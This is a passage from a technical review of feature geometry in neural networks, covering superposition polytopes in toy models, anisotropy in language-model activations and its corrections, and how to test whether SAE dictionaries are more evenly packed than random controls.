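$$W=\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0&0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = WW^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32&0&0\\0&\tfrac32&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

S stretches the rock-paper-scissors plane by 3/2 and the coin axis by 2. For a localised feature, D is the squared length of its vector divided by the stretch factor, so D is 2/3 for each of rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for each of heads and tails. These values add up to 3, the full capacity.

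Tilting heads towards the plane of the hand game, to (0.6, 0, 0.8), makes it overlap with all four other features. Its D falls to 0.46, and the total falls to 2.86. Heads no longer lies in one eigenspace, and the groups are no longer separate.

Listing the features in a different order rearranges the table of overlaps but leaves S unchanged. Rotating the whole space changes S but not its stretch factors. We can therefore recover the two groups from five unlabelled vectors, but only because their stretch factors differ. Two perpendicular triangles would both have a factor of 3/2, so S would have a single four-dimensional eigenspace containing all six vectors. An irregular tight frame of six vectors would look the same, so we would have to look at the overlaps to tell them apart.

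Scherlis and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that models at full capacity divide into perpendicular groups of this kind. Ivanov and colleagues added a way to identify the exact shape of a group from its table of overlaps, and tested whether trained models reach full capacity. They ran 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The total of D was close to d throughout, but fell slightly short for the sparsest features.

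Part of that agreement would occur by chance. If a model stored all 1,024 features as vectors of equal length in random directions, the total would be about 67% of capacity in 512 dimensions but 99% in 16. For 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 98%. Near-full capacity, like a low average overlap, is therefore weak evidence of packing when features far outnumber dimensions.

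### What the shapes depend on

The division into small polytopes depends on the training objective. Scherlis and colleagues trained a network to compute a weighted sum of squared feature strengths, using fewer neurons than features and a quadratic activation in place of the ReLU. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i \left(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

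Here vᵢ is the weight of feature i in the target, and κ is the average fourth power of a feature's strength, which grows as features become sparser. Sharing dimensions helps only if κ is above 3. For strengths spread uniformly around zero, this requires features to be active on fewer than 60% of inputs. In this model, the features that shared dimensions formed one large group with little visible order.

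The second term of the loss suggests why: it counts negative overlaps as heavily as positive ones, so it doesn't favour obtuse angles. For vectors of equal length, every tight frame minimises this term, whether regular or not. Scherlis and colleagues offer another reason. Within one group, a feature's capacity determines the length of its vector up to a common scale, which suits the quadratic loss. Several small groups can each have their own scale, which seems to help the ReLU model.

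The toy-model result is solid. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the clusters of D, although some later replications were narrower. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), for example, reproduced the antipodal pair exactly but left out the larger polytopes. It is much less certain that the shapes occur outside toy models. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the shapes were at least partly specific to their model. Two of them later found that the shapes often become cleaner with longer training and more features to fit into the available space.

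Features in language also don't meet the assumptions behind the regular shapes. They differ enormously in frequency and importance, and changing the frequency of a single feature was enough to distort a pentagon in a toy model. They also occur together, which changes how feature directions are arranged even in toy models.

A more basic problem is that these shapes can account for only a small share of a large dictionary. The values of D cannot add up to more than d, and every shape in the table has D of at least 3/8, so at most 2,048 directions in 768 dimensions can belong to such shapes. That is about 6% of a dictionary of 32,000. If the model really has that many features, most of them must be arranged in some other way.

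### Looking for polytopes in large models

Some small groups could still form regular polytopes, and these would be easy to see. Their members would overlap with each other by about −1, −1/2 or −1/3, and have almost no overlap with anything outside the group. Among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap is only about 0.22 in magnitude.

However, some methods would find polytopes in any model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the polytopes reported for categories of concepts arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. Any three unrelated directions there are nearly perpendicular, so their tips form an almost perfect equilateral triangle. Subtracting the average of the three, a common preprocessing step, leaves vectors almost exactly 120 degrees apart. The result looks just like the toy model's triangle, but it isn't evidence of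 what training did. A genuine triangle would have overlaps of −1/2 even before the average was subtracted.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) notes that early plots of sparse autoencoder features showed related features grouped together, whereas the directions in the toy model were nearly perpendicular. These plots were flattened maps, which can distort angles, so they are weak evidence about packing.

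In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional versions) in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Levinson sorted a dictionary of 16,384 directions from one layer into groups that lay close to low-dimensional subspaces, then tested whether each group's contributions to the activations filled a simplex. Thirteen groups became candidates, eleven with three corners and two with four, compared with three candidates from random groups of the same sizes.

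Levinson then tested whether a point's position within the simplex predicted the model's next token better than any single direction in the group did. Five of the thirteen candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. This comparison is weak because it has so few controls. If candidate and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the candidate groups about 29% of the time.

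Levinson looked for activations that mix a few underlying states and so fall within a simplex, with a corner for each state. In the most convincing group of directions, the corners roughly matched text in the first, second and third person. The groups contained between 4 and 26 directions. This is tentative evidence that some groups have a meaningful structure. Even a firm result would not show that the directions are optimally packed like the toy model's polytopes, because the simplex describes where activations fall rather than the angles between directions.

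## Remove what all vectors share: anisotropy in embeddings

In a toy model, researchers can read the feature directions from the weights. In a trained language model, they often have to start from activations, and the activations for two unrelated inputs can have a cosine close to 1. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy, and an even spread isotropy. Much of the similarity often comes from a component that all the activations share, so researchers have to remove that component before they can use angles to compare content.

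### How a shared component raises every cosine

Suppose each activation has length 1 and is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The part m is the same for every input, and the part r depends on the input. For two inputs, the cosine is

$$h\cdot h' = \lVert m\rVert^2 + r\cdot r'$$

If the inputs are unrelated and their r parts point in independent random directions, the last term averages zero. So if m accounts for half of each vector's squared length, unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.008, so nearly all unrelated pairs fall between 0.48 and 0.52. Subtracting m leaves the r parts, whose cosines centre on zero again.

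More generally, if m accounts for a share s of each vector's squared length and the r parts have a cosine of c, the raw cosine is s + (1−s)c. When s is 0.99, unrelated inputs have a raw cosine of 0.99 and identical inputs have a raw cosine of 1. A raw cosine of 0.995 therefore means the r parts have a cosine of 0.5.

If s is the same for every input, raw cosines still rank pairs correctly. They can misrank pairs when s varies. For example, two unrelated inputs with a share of 0.8 have a cosine of about 0.8, while two related inputs with a share of 0.5, whose r parts have a cosine of 0.5, have a cosine of only 0.75.

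*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found anisotropy in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, three early models that compute a word's vector from its context. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine between two random words was almost 1. Current models can be just as anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters on text in ten languages. In the layers where the languages shared most, random pairs of activations had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. But the amount of anisotropy depends on the model. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) measured an average cosine of only 0.46 in the speech model wav2vec2.

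*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the shared component more directly by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. For vectors of equal length, the square of this ratio is almost exactly the average cosine, so the ratio is 0.71 in the example above.

The division matters because the length of the mean vector also depends on the scale of the vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares the input embedding matrices of six models. The mean vector had a length of 22 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, which Shravan interprets as about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B. However, the average cosine was 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, so the vectors in GPT-OSS-120B share less.

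### Why the average cosine is not enough

A set of vectors can have an average cosine of zero and still be very uneven. If all of them lie on one line, half on each side of zero, their cosines average out although they use a single dimension. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2022) proposed a different measure in *IsoScore*, based on the variances λ along the principal components (the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance, in order). Their formula simplifies to

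$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{d-1}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here k is an effective number of dimensions. If 50 components have equal variance and the rest have none, k is 50. The score is 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when the points lie on a line. The score is a better measure of how much of the space the vectors use, but it ignores the shared mean, because variance measures spread around the mean. Reporting both numbers therefore makes sense.

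Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But accounting for 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. Subtracting the mean should therefore remove most of the anisotropy in OPT-6.7B, but in Qwen3-8B it would still leave nearly all the variation in a plane.

A few unusual tokens can cause both problems. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging activations over a whole text gave cosines near 1.000 for almost any pair of words, because the first token's activation was so large that it dominated the average. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these large activations also keep nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers in Qwen3-4B. If one token in a hundred has an activation 100 times longer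 than the rest, always in the same direction, it accounts for about 99% of the variance. This may partly explain why two components were enough in Qwen3-8B. It therefore makes sense to leave out the first token before applying any of the corrections below.

### Four corrections and what each can destroy

**Centring** subtracts the average activation. It is the mildest correction because it leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged. But it removes whatever is constant in the sample. If every text is in English, it removes the component for English, so we should estimate the mean from varied inputs. Centring also shifts the zero point, so the reading for an absent feature becomes negative.

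Centring a small set of vectors can create overlaps that weren't there before. If F vectors of equal length are perpendicular to each other, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine of −1/(F−1). This is −0.11 for ten vectors and −1/2 for three, which puts the three vectors 120° apart in a spurious triangle.

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) subtracts the mean and then **removes the top components**, about d/100 of them for d-dimensional vectors. Mu and Viswanath studied word2vec, GloVe and similar methods, which give each word one fixed vector. The length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. Even after centring, most word vectors had much of their length in about ten of 300 dimensions, and the top two components largely tracked how common a word was.

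This improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity by 1.7% on average over seven datasets, although GloVe got worse on one of them. Accuracy on analogies rose by only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this gain was smaller because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels much of what they share. Subtraction also cancels the shared mean in feature directions that researchers compute as the difference between two average activations, so centring doesn't change them.

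The top components can also contain the answer a model is about to give, so removing them could remove the answer. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach et al., 2026) tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions. In each model, IsoScore dropped sharply between two layers in the middle or later part of the network, and the activations formed clusters by answer at the same point. In Qwen3-8B, the match between clusters and correct answers rose from 0.16 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Raising isotropy at that layer broke up the clusters and significantly reduced accuracy.

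Keeping only the top components can be just as damaging, because a component's variance is a poor guide to whether it matters. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of the text in the layers where two components held nearly all the variance. The probes were at chance on those two components, but 96% to 99% accurate on the remaining ones.

**Standardising** divides each coordinate by its standard deviation after centring. The main reason to do this comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), which found that a few "rogue" coordinates, often only one to three, dominated the cosines in several language models. These weren't the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour, and standardising reduced their influence. But its effect depends on the choice of axes. If all the variance in a plane lies along the diagonal, both coordinates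 have the same standard deviation, so standardising leaves the cosines unchanged. It also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise.

**Whitening** removes correlations as well and gives every direction a variance of 1. If μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, the whitened activation is

$$\tilde h = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

and a feature direction w becomes Σ^(−1/2)w. This requires more samples than dimensions, and it magnifies errors most in the directions with the least variance. It also changes the angles that we want to measure.

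Whitening can erase a real overlap between features and create one that the model doesn't have. For example, if two independent features in a plane have equal variance and an overlap of 0.6, whitening makes their directions perpendicular. If the two features are instead perpendicular and their strengths have a correlation of 0.5, whitening gives them an overlap of −0.5.

Whitening can make a set of directions look well packed. If all features are independent and have equal variance, Σ is proportional to the matrix S used to calculate leverage. Whitening then turns any set of feature directions that spans the space into a tight frame, which automatically passes a test for even coverage. Some tests for hierarchy use the causal inner product, which also whitens, but with the covariance of the output vectors.

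All four corrections treat the activations as a single cloud. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that activations can form separate clusters and be spread evenly within each one. Subtracting each cluster's own mean would make the whole set look even, but it would also remove the differences between clusters, which may carry the meaning.

It isn't clear that more isotropy helps the model itself. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions the value of methods that impose it, and in the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the two most anisotropic model families also transferred skills between languages best. We correct for anisotropy to make measurements easier to interpret.

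### The dispute over the cause

An early explanation, from Gao, He and colleagues (2019) in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, concerns rare tokens. Let uⱼ be the output vector that the model compares with its last activation h to score token j, and let pⱼ be the probability that it gives to that token. The gradient of the standard training loss is

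$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where yⱼ is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Training moves uⱼ against this gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards h and every other token's vector moves away from it. A token that almost never occurs is almost always pushed away. If the activations share a component, all the rare tokens drift in the opposite direction together.

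Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* by limiting part of the gradient for rare tokens. This reduced the problem and improved text generation. The explanation works well for token vectors, but it is less clear why it would apply to activations deep inside the network.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that the transformer architecture itself causes anisotropy. Self-attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, weighting them by the inner products of query and key vectors. All the character- and byte-level models they tested were anisotropic in at least one layer, even though such models have few rare tokens. So were speech transformers and most image transformers, but most convolutional image networks were not. Even an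 untrained transformer block slightly raised the average cosine similarity between random inputs. As BERT trained, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions while attention concentrated on fewer tokens, which suggests that a shared component helps attention to be selective.

*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embeddings, and that training had adjusted the final normalisation step to make them so. This shows that a transformer's output can be isotropic. But if the final normalisation removes something that the earlier layers share, the result is weaker evidence about the layers that a monitor would usually read.

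Self-attention isn't necessary for anisotropy either. *Lost in State Space* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model without self-attention. Training settings matter too. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small language models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) and found that the number of dimensions the models' output matrices effectively used depended strongly on batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

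Several causes seem to contribute to anisotropy, and "inherent" is too strong a word if it means that every transformer must be highly anisotropic. We can't predict how anisotropic a model will be from its architecture, so we have to measure anisotropy in each model and layer.

### Activations and feature directions can differ

Activations can be anisotropic even when feature directions are not crowded together. Suppose all feature directions are perpendicular, but one feature is always active at the same strength and accounts for half of each activation's squared length. If the other features vary around zero, unrelated activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.5.

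Feature directions can also nearly coincide when the activations are isotropic. For example, three feature directions might lie in a plane, with one vertical and the other two 10 degrees above and below the horizontal, so that the last two overlap by 0.94. If the three features' strengths are independent with mean 0, and their variances are 0.94 for the vertical feature and 0.5 for each of the others, the activations have the same variance in every direction. The activations then have an average cosine of 0 and an IsoScore of 1.

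So we can't tell from the cosines and IsoScores of activations whether feature directions are random, packed or structured. We need the directions themselves, taken from weights, probes or learned dictionaries, because their spectra are a more direct test. The vectors in the input embedding matrix are the easiest to obtain. Luisto measured their cosines in older models (*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, 2025), and Shravan measured them in newer ones.

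| Vectors compared | Average cosine | Source | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues | Activations |
| Activations in BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | Holmström and colleagues | Activations |
| Input token vectors in BERT (base, uncased) | 0.44 | Luisto | Token directions |
| Input token vectors in GPT-2 (small) | 0.27 | Luisto | Token directions |
| Input token vectors in SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | Shravan | Token directions |
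| Input token vectors in Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | Shravan | Token directions |
| Input token vectors in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | Shravan | Token directions |

The two Qwen3 models differ in size, but the contrast between 0.99 and 0.02 suggests that activations can consist almost entirely of a shared component even when token vectors have almost none. Token vectors can have a low average similarity without being random. After centring the vectors, Shravan found that the nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3 were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. Such pairs are too rare to affect the average much.

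Even after centring, 1/√d may underestimate how much cosines vary by chance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) studied the vectors that individual layers add to the activations in a Llama model. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, but the added vectors were concentrated in about 500 to 800. For adjacent layers and different tokens, the cosines averaged −0.004, so there was almost no shared component. But their standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in the full space. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the six that 1/√d would imply.

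We can estimate this wider spread from the covariance matrix. For centred random vectors with covariance Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√k, where k is the effective number of dimensions in the IsoScore formula. A standard deviation of 0.033 corresponds to a k of roughly 940. If feature directions are confined to the part of the space that the activations use, a control drawn evenly from all d dimensions will make ordinary overlaps look meaningful. A control with the same covariance as the activations accounts for this confinement, and we can compare the directions with both controls.

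## Measure a trained model against the baselines

Anyone with a matrix of feature directions can compare it with chance and with optimal packing without running the model. The comparison took Borobia and colleagues only seconds per matrix. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the directions and choosing controls, because a poor choice can make random directions look structured or hide real structure.

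### Prepare the directions

Every direction needs to be scaled to length 1 first, because leverage depends on length even though cosines don't. If 1% of the vectors in a large random set are a tenth as long as the rest, their leverage is about a hundredth of the others', and the average cross-talk under the best readout roughly doubles, although every vector still points the same way. The effect was much larger in small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained to minimise squared error. Average cross-talk there was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, mainly because the vectors had very different lengths.

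If the directions come from an SAE, it helps to check for dead entries, which the SAE almost never uses. They have almost no effect on the rebuilt activations but still count in every geometric measurement. They also receive little training signal, so they may stay near their random starting directions and make the dictionary look more random than the entries the SAE does use. Finding them requires running the model on a large sample of text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) counted an entry as dead if its activation frequency was below one in a million. Only 0.1% of the entries in their fully trained dictionaries were dead, but the share varies between dictionaries and is likely to be highest in very wide ones.

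The next step is to compute the average overlap. If it is clearly above zero, the directions share a component, and it makes sense to repeat every measurement after subtracting the directions' mean from each one. With thousands of directions, this subtraction creates almost no spurious overlap.

### Take four measurements

We can start with the full histogram of overlaps, comparing its standard deviation with 1/√d and then counting the pairs in the tail. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the DINOv2 dictionary, a random set should have at most one or two pairs with an overlap above 0.22 in magnitude. Any pair well beyond that threshold is worth inspecting.

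A simple test for packing is to divide the variance of the absolute overlaps by the mean squared overlap. For random directions in a large space, this ratio is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. In an equiangular frame it is zero, because all the absolute overlaps are equal. Tight clusters push it above 36%. But a component shared by the directions can make the ratio low even when they are not packed. For example, overlaps that average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.05 give a ratio of only about 1%.

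The singular values of the matrix describe how evenly the directions cover the space. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues λ of S, the sum of wwᵀ over all directions. In a tight frame they all equal √(F/d). In a random set they lie roughly between √(F/d) − 1 and √(F/d) + 1, and a steeper decline means that the directions crowd into fewer dimensions. The singular values also determine the mean squared overlap exactly:

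$$\text{mean squared overlap} = \frac{F/k-1}{F-1} \approx \frac1k-\frac1F, \qquad k=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here k is the effective number of dimensions, calculated as in the IsoScore formula but without centring. A steep spectrum therefore always comes with larger typical overlaps, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence of structure.

Finally, compute the leverage of each direction and the ratio R of the average cross-talk under the best linear readout to its theoretical minimum. R is 1 when all leverages are equal. If they vary only a little, with a standard deviation that is a fraction v of their mean, then

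$$R \approx 1+\frac{F}{F-d}\,v^2$$

| Measurement (32,000 directions, 768 dimensions) | Random set | Ideal equiangular frame | Clustered or crowded directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs overlapping by more than 0.22 | about 0 or 1 | none | many |
| Variance of absolute overlaps as a share of their mean square | 0.36 | 0 | above 0.36 if clustered |
| Singular values | 5.5 to 7.5 | all 6.5 | some much larger than others |
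| Leverage ratio R | about 1.000 | 1 | usually above 1 |

### Choose controls for each explanation

A random set with the same F and d shows what chance alone produces. One set is usually enough for averages, because they vary little between draws. Borobia and colleagues drew one set for each of the seven sizes they needed. The largest overlap varies more, so it is better to draw several sets when measuring it.

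An optimised frame from a numerical search shows how far packing could reduce the largest overlaps. The search takes a lot of compute and adds little if the dictionary already has heavier tails than the random set. A random tight frame takes less compute and can serve as a control for R, which is exactly 1 for any tight frame.

A third control is a set of random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens, drew vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scaled them to length 1.

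This control matters for leverage too. Drawing vectors from an uneven normal distribution gives them unequal lengths, and scaling them to length 1 then makes their leverages unequal. Expanding the leverage formula for small variations gives, when F is much larger than d,

$$R \approx 1+2\left(\frac1k-\frac1d\right)$$

For example, in 768 dimensions with k = 100, R would be about 1.017, far above the value for an evenly spread random set, even though the directions were still drawn at random.

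None of these controls accounts for the SAE's own training, which might produce uneven directions from any input. Training another SAE by the same recipe on an untrained copy of the model would test that. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of copy. One had the model's original weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The third was similar but kept the trained token vectors. The third seems the most demanding control for geometry, because trained token vectors already place related tokens near each other.

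### Forty released matrices are less even than random

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices with 576 to 4,096 dimensions, taken from five model families. Twenty-four were SAE dictionaries. The other 16 were MLP output matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. MLP blocks are the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, and they use these matrices to add their neurons' outputs to the activations.

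All 40 matrices had a higher R than their random controls, with values from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so even the best linear readouts had up to 20% more average cross-talk than the minimum. Training had spread the directions no more evenly than chance would, and if anything less evenly, which is strong evidence against optimal packing of the matrices as a whole. The agreement across all 40 is weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because many of the matrices came from different layers of the same model.

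| Directions | Leverage ratio R |
|---|---|
| Seven random controls | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs for an untrained copy of SmolLM2-135M, ten layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| SAE for trained SmolLM2-135M, layer 3 (its lowest value) | 1.0105 |
| SAE for trained SmolLM2-135M, deepest layer | 1.0319 |
| SAEs for Pythia-160M, three widths | 1.0674, 1.0749 and 1.0734 |
| SAE for Qwen3-8B, last layer | 1.0178 |
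| SAE for Qwen3-8B, layer 17 | 1.2018 |

R varied greatly between layers. In the three sets of Qwen dictionaries, it was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the deepest one, but the other models did not follow this pattern. A result for one layer may therefore be a poor predictor of the result for the next.

Dictionary size mattered much less. For Pythia-160M, R barely changed between 5 and 85 directions per dimension, although the relative spread of leverages rose from 0.28 to 0.47. R depends mostly on the directions with the least leverage, and the additional spread was probably among those with the most. This is why the approximation based on v fails for wide spreads. For the widest Pythia dictionary, it gives an R of about 1.22, while the actual value is 1.07.

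### The untrained copy removes most of the excess

The most informative comparison is between two sets of SAEs that EleutherAI trained by the same recipe on the same data, one for SmolLM2-135M and the other for a randomly initialised copy of it. Across the ten layers that Borobia and colleagues compared, every dictionary for the trained model had a higher R (at least 1.0105) than any dictionary for the untrained copy (at most 1.0065).

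The untrained copy's dictionaries remained well above the random controls, although Borobia and colleagues describe them as returning to the floor. SAE training therefore seems to cause some unevenness by itself. It could account for between a third and two thirds of the trained model's excess over 1 in layer 3, but only 12% to 20% in the deepest layer. The lowest R among the 40 released matrices, 1.0055, is within the range for the untrained copy, so that matrix provides little evidence of learned structure.

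The remaining excess seems to depend on what the model learned, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the meanings of the features. Training also changes the overall shape of the activations, whereas the random controls were all spread evenly over the space. By the approximation above, random directions with about 57 effective dimensions out of 576 would match the deepest SmolLM2 layer. About 10 effective dimensions out of 4,096 would match layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, although the approximation is rough for such small numbers. A control with matched covariance would show whether the excess is larger than the overall shape alone would produce.

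The evidence is also limited because Borobia and colleagues had only one trained–untrained pair, from a small model, and left dead entries in every dictionary. Unequal numbers of dead entries in the two sets could account for part of the difference. The result still seems more likely than not to hold in other models, because all ten layers agreed and the gap was large in some of them. A second pair, with dead entries removed, would be much better evidence than more unpaired dictionaries.

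### Features that look meaningful in untrained models

The untrained copy gives a very different impression when we look at its features instead of their angles. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. They then used a standard automated test of interpretability, in which a language model reads examples that activate an SAE entry and writes a description of the entry. The same model then receives texts with certain tokens marked and judges from the description whether those tokens activate the entry.

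In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

This suggests that the SAEs were finding structure in the text, which even a random network preserves. An untrained transformer gives the same token a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can learn an entry that detects "Tuesday" without the model having learned anything about days. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but entries for the randomised models continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

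It also suggests why the dictionaries for untrained SmolLM2 were so close to random. A randomly initialised model has random token vectors, so dictionary entries that detect single tokens should point in nearly random directions. The untrained copy is therefore a good control for the effects of SAE training, but a weak one for the effects of training the model, which changes both the token vectors and the layers. A copy with trained token vectors and random layers would separate the geometry of the vocabulary from the geometry of features computed later.

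So features can be readable even when their geometry is near-random, and their readability is not evidence that the geometry is learned.

### An image model with heavy tails and opposite pairs

Fel and colleagues compared their 32,000 DINOv2 directions with a random set and with the best packing their solver found. The distribution of overlaps between the learned directions had heavier tails and a flatter central peak than either baseline, and the dictionary's singular values fell more steeply. Training had moved the dictionary from its random starting point towards larger overlaps, whereas optimal packing keeps overlaps small.

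However, an unusual constraint on their SAE affects these results. To make the dictionary more consistent between training runs, they required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that added up to 1. In practice, they averaged over 128,000 typical activations from 1.4 million images. Any unevenness in the activations therefore carries over to the dictionary. Averaging can even amplify a shared component. For example, if two activations are unrelated except for a shared component that makes up half of each one's squared length, that component makes up two thirds of the squared length of their average.

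Fel and colleagues suggest that the same result could also arise because an SAE that minimises squared error should place more directions where the activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence for this from the language model Gemma-2-2B. They fixed an SAE's dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. It explained 43% of the variance in the activations when the directions were evenly spread, and 57% when they matched the activations' covariance. Uneven directions therefore help reconstruction even when they aren't fitted to individual features.

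The uneven spread of feature directions could alone explain much of the heavy tail. If the dictionary had 200 effective dimensions instead of 768, the standard deviation of random overlaps would rise from 0.036 to 0.071, and the largest overlap from 0.22 to around 0.4. Without a control with the same covariance, we can't tell how much of the tail comes from particular relationships between features.

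The few antipodal pairs, with overlaps close to −1, are harder to explain this way. Many of them represented visual opposites, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Even with 200 effective dimensions, an overlap of −0.9 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. A shared component would make such pairs less likely, because it raises every overlap. If it made up half of each direction's squared length, no overlap could be negative. The pairs therefore seem to be real structure in the dictionary, although an SAE that allows only positive strengths may have split one two-sided feature into two entries.

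Fel and colleagues also selected the 100 directions that mattered most for each of three tasks: classifying images, dividing them into regions, and estimating depth. Directions important for the same task overlapped more than random selections from the dictionary did. Random selections are a better baseline than evenly spread vectors because they share the dictionary's constraints. But some of the extra overlap may come from how the directions were selected. The measure of importance included each direction's inner product with the weights of a linear probe for the task. If 100 directions each overlap by 0.3 with one weight vector, their overlaps with one another will average about 0.09 for that reason alone.

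They found only a weak link between geometry and use. The correlation between how strongly two directions were active together and how much they overlapped was 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation. Even this may overstate the link. If Z contains the strengths and D the directions, then

$$\sum_{i,j}(Z^{\top}Z)_{ij}\,(DD^{\top})_{ij}=\lVert ZD\rVert^2$$

The left-hand side sums the products of joint activity and overlap. The right-hand side is the total squared length of the rebuilt activations, which can't be negative. As Fel and colleagues note, some positive association between joint activity and overlap may therefore be a property of linear reconstruction in general.

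### When a dictionary differs from the model

These SAE results describe dictionaries, and a dictionary's angles can differ from those of the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth, a simpler design called TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

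The dictionary's directions may also stay close to where they started. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, and 86% at the end. To test how much movement an SAE needs, Korznikov and colleagues trained others whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting positions. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted ones. They did about as well at changing one fact in the model's output without changing others, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72.

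Across three layers from two models, the unrestricted SAEs explained significantly more variance than the restricted and frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher on changing facts in 20. But an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations quite well with mostly random directions, so a dictionary that looks random is weak evidence that the model's features are arranged randomly. A clear departure from random is more informative, especially if the untrained copy lacks it.

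If the SAE's initial weights are available, the cosine between each direction and its starting position shows how far the direction has moved. If not, retraining the SAE from different random weights shows which directions reappear. Restricting the measurements to directions that have moved far from their start, or that appear in both runs, should make the result depend more on the model than on the SAE's random initialization.

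### Frequent features in a toy model come closer to optimal packing

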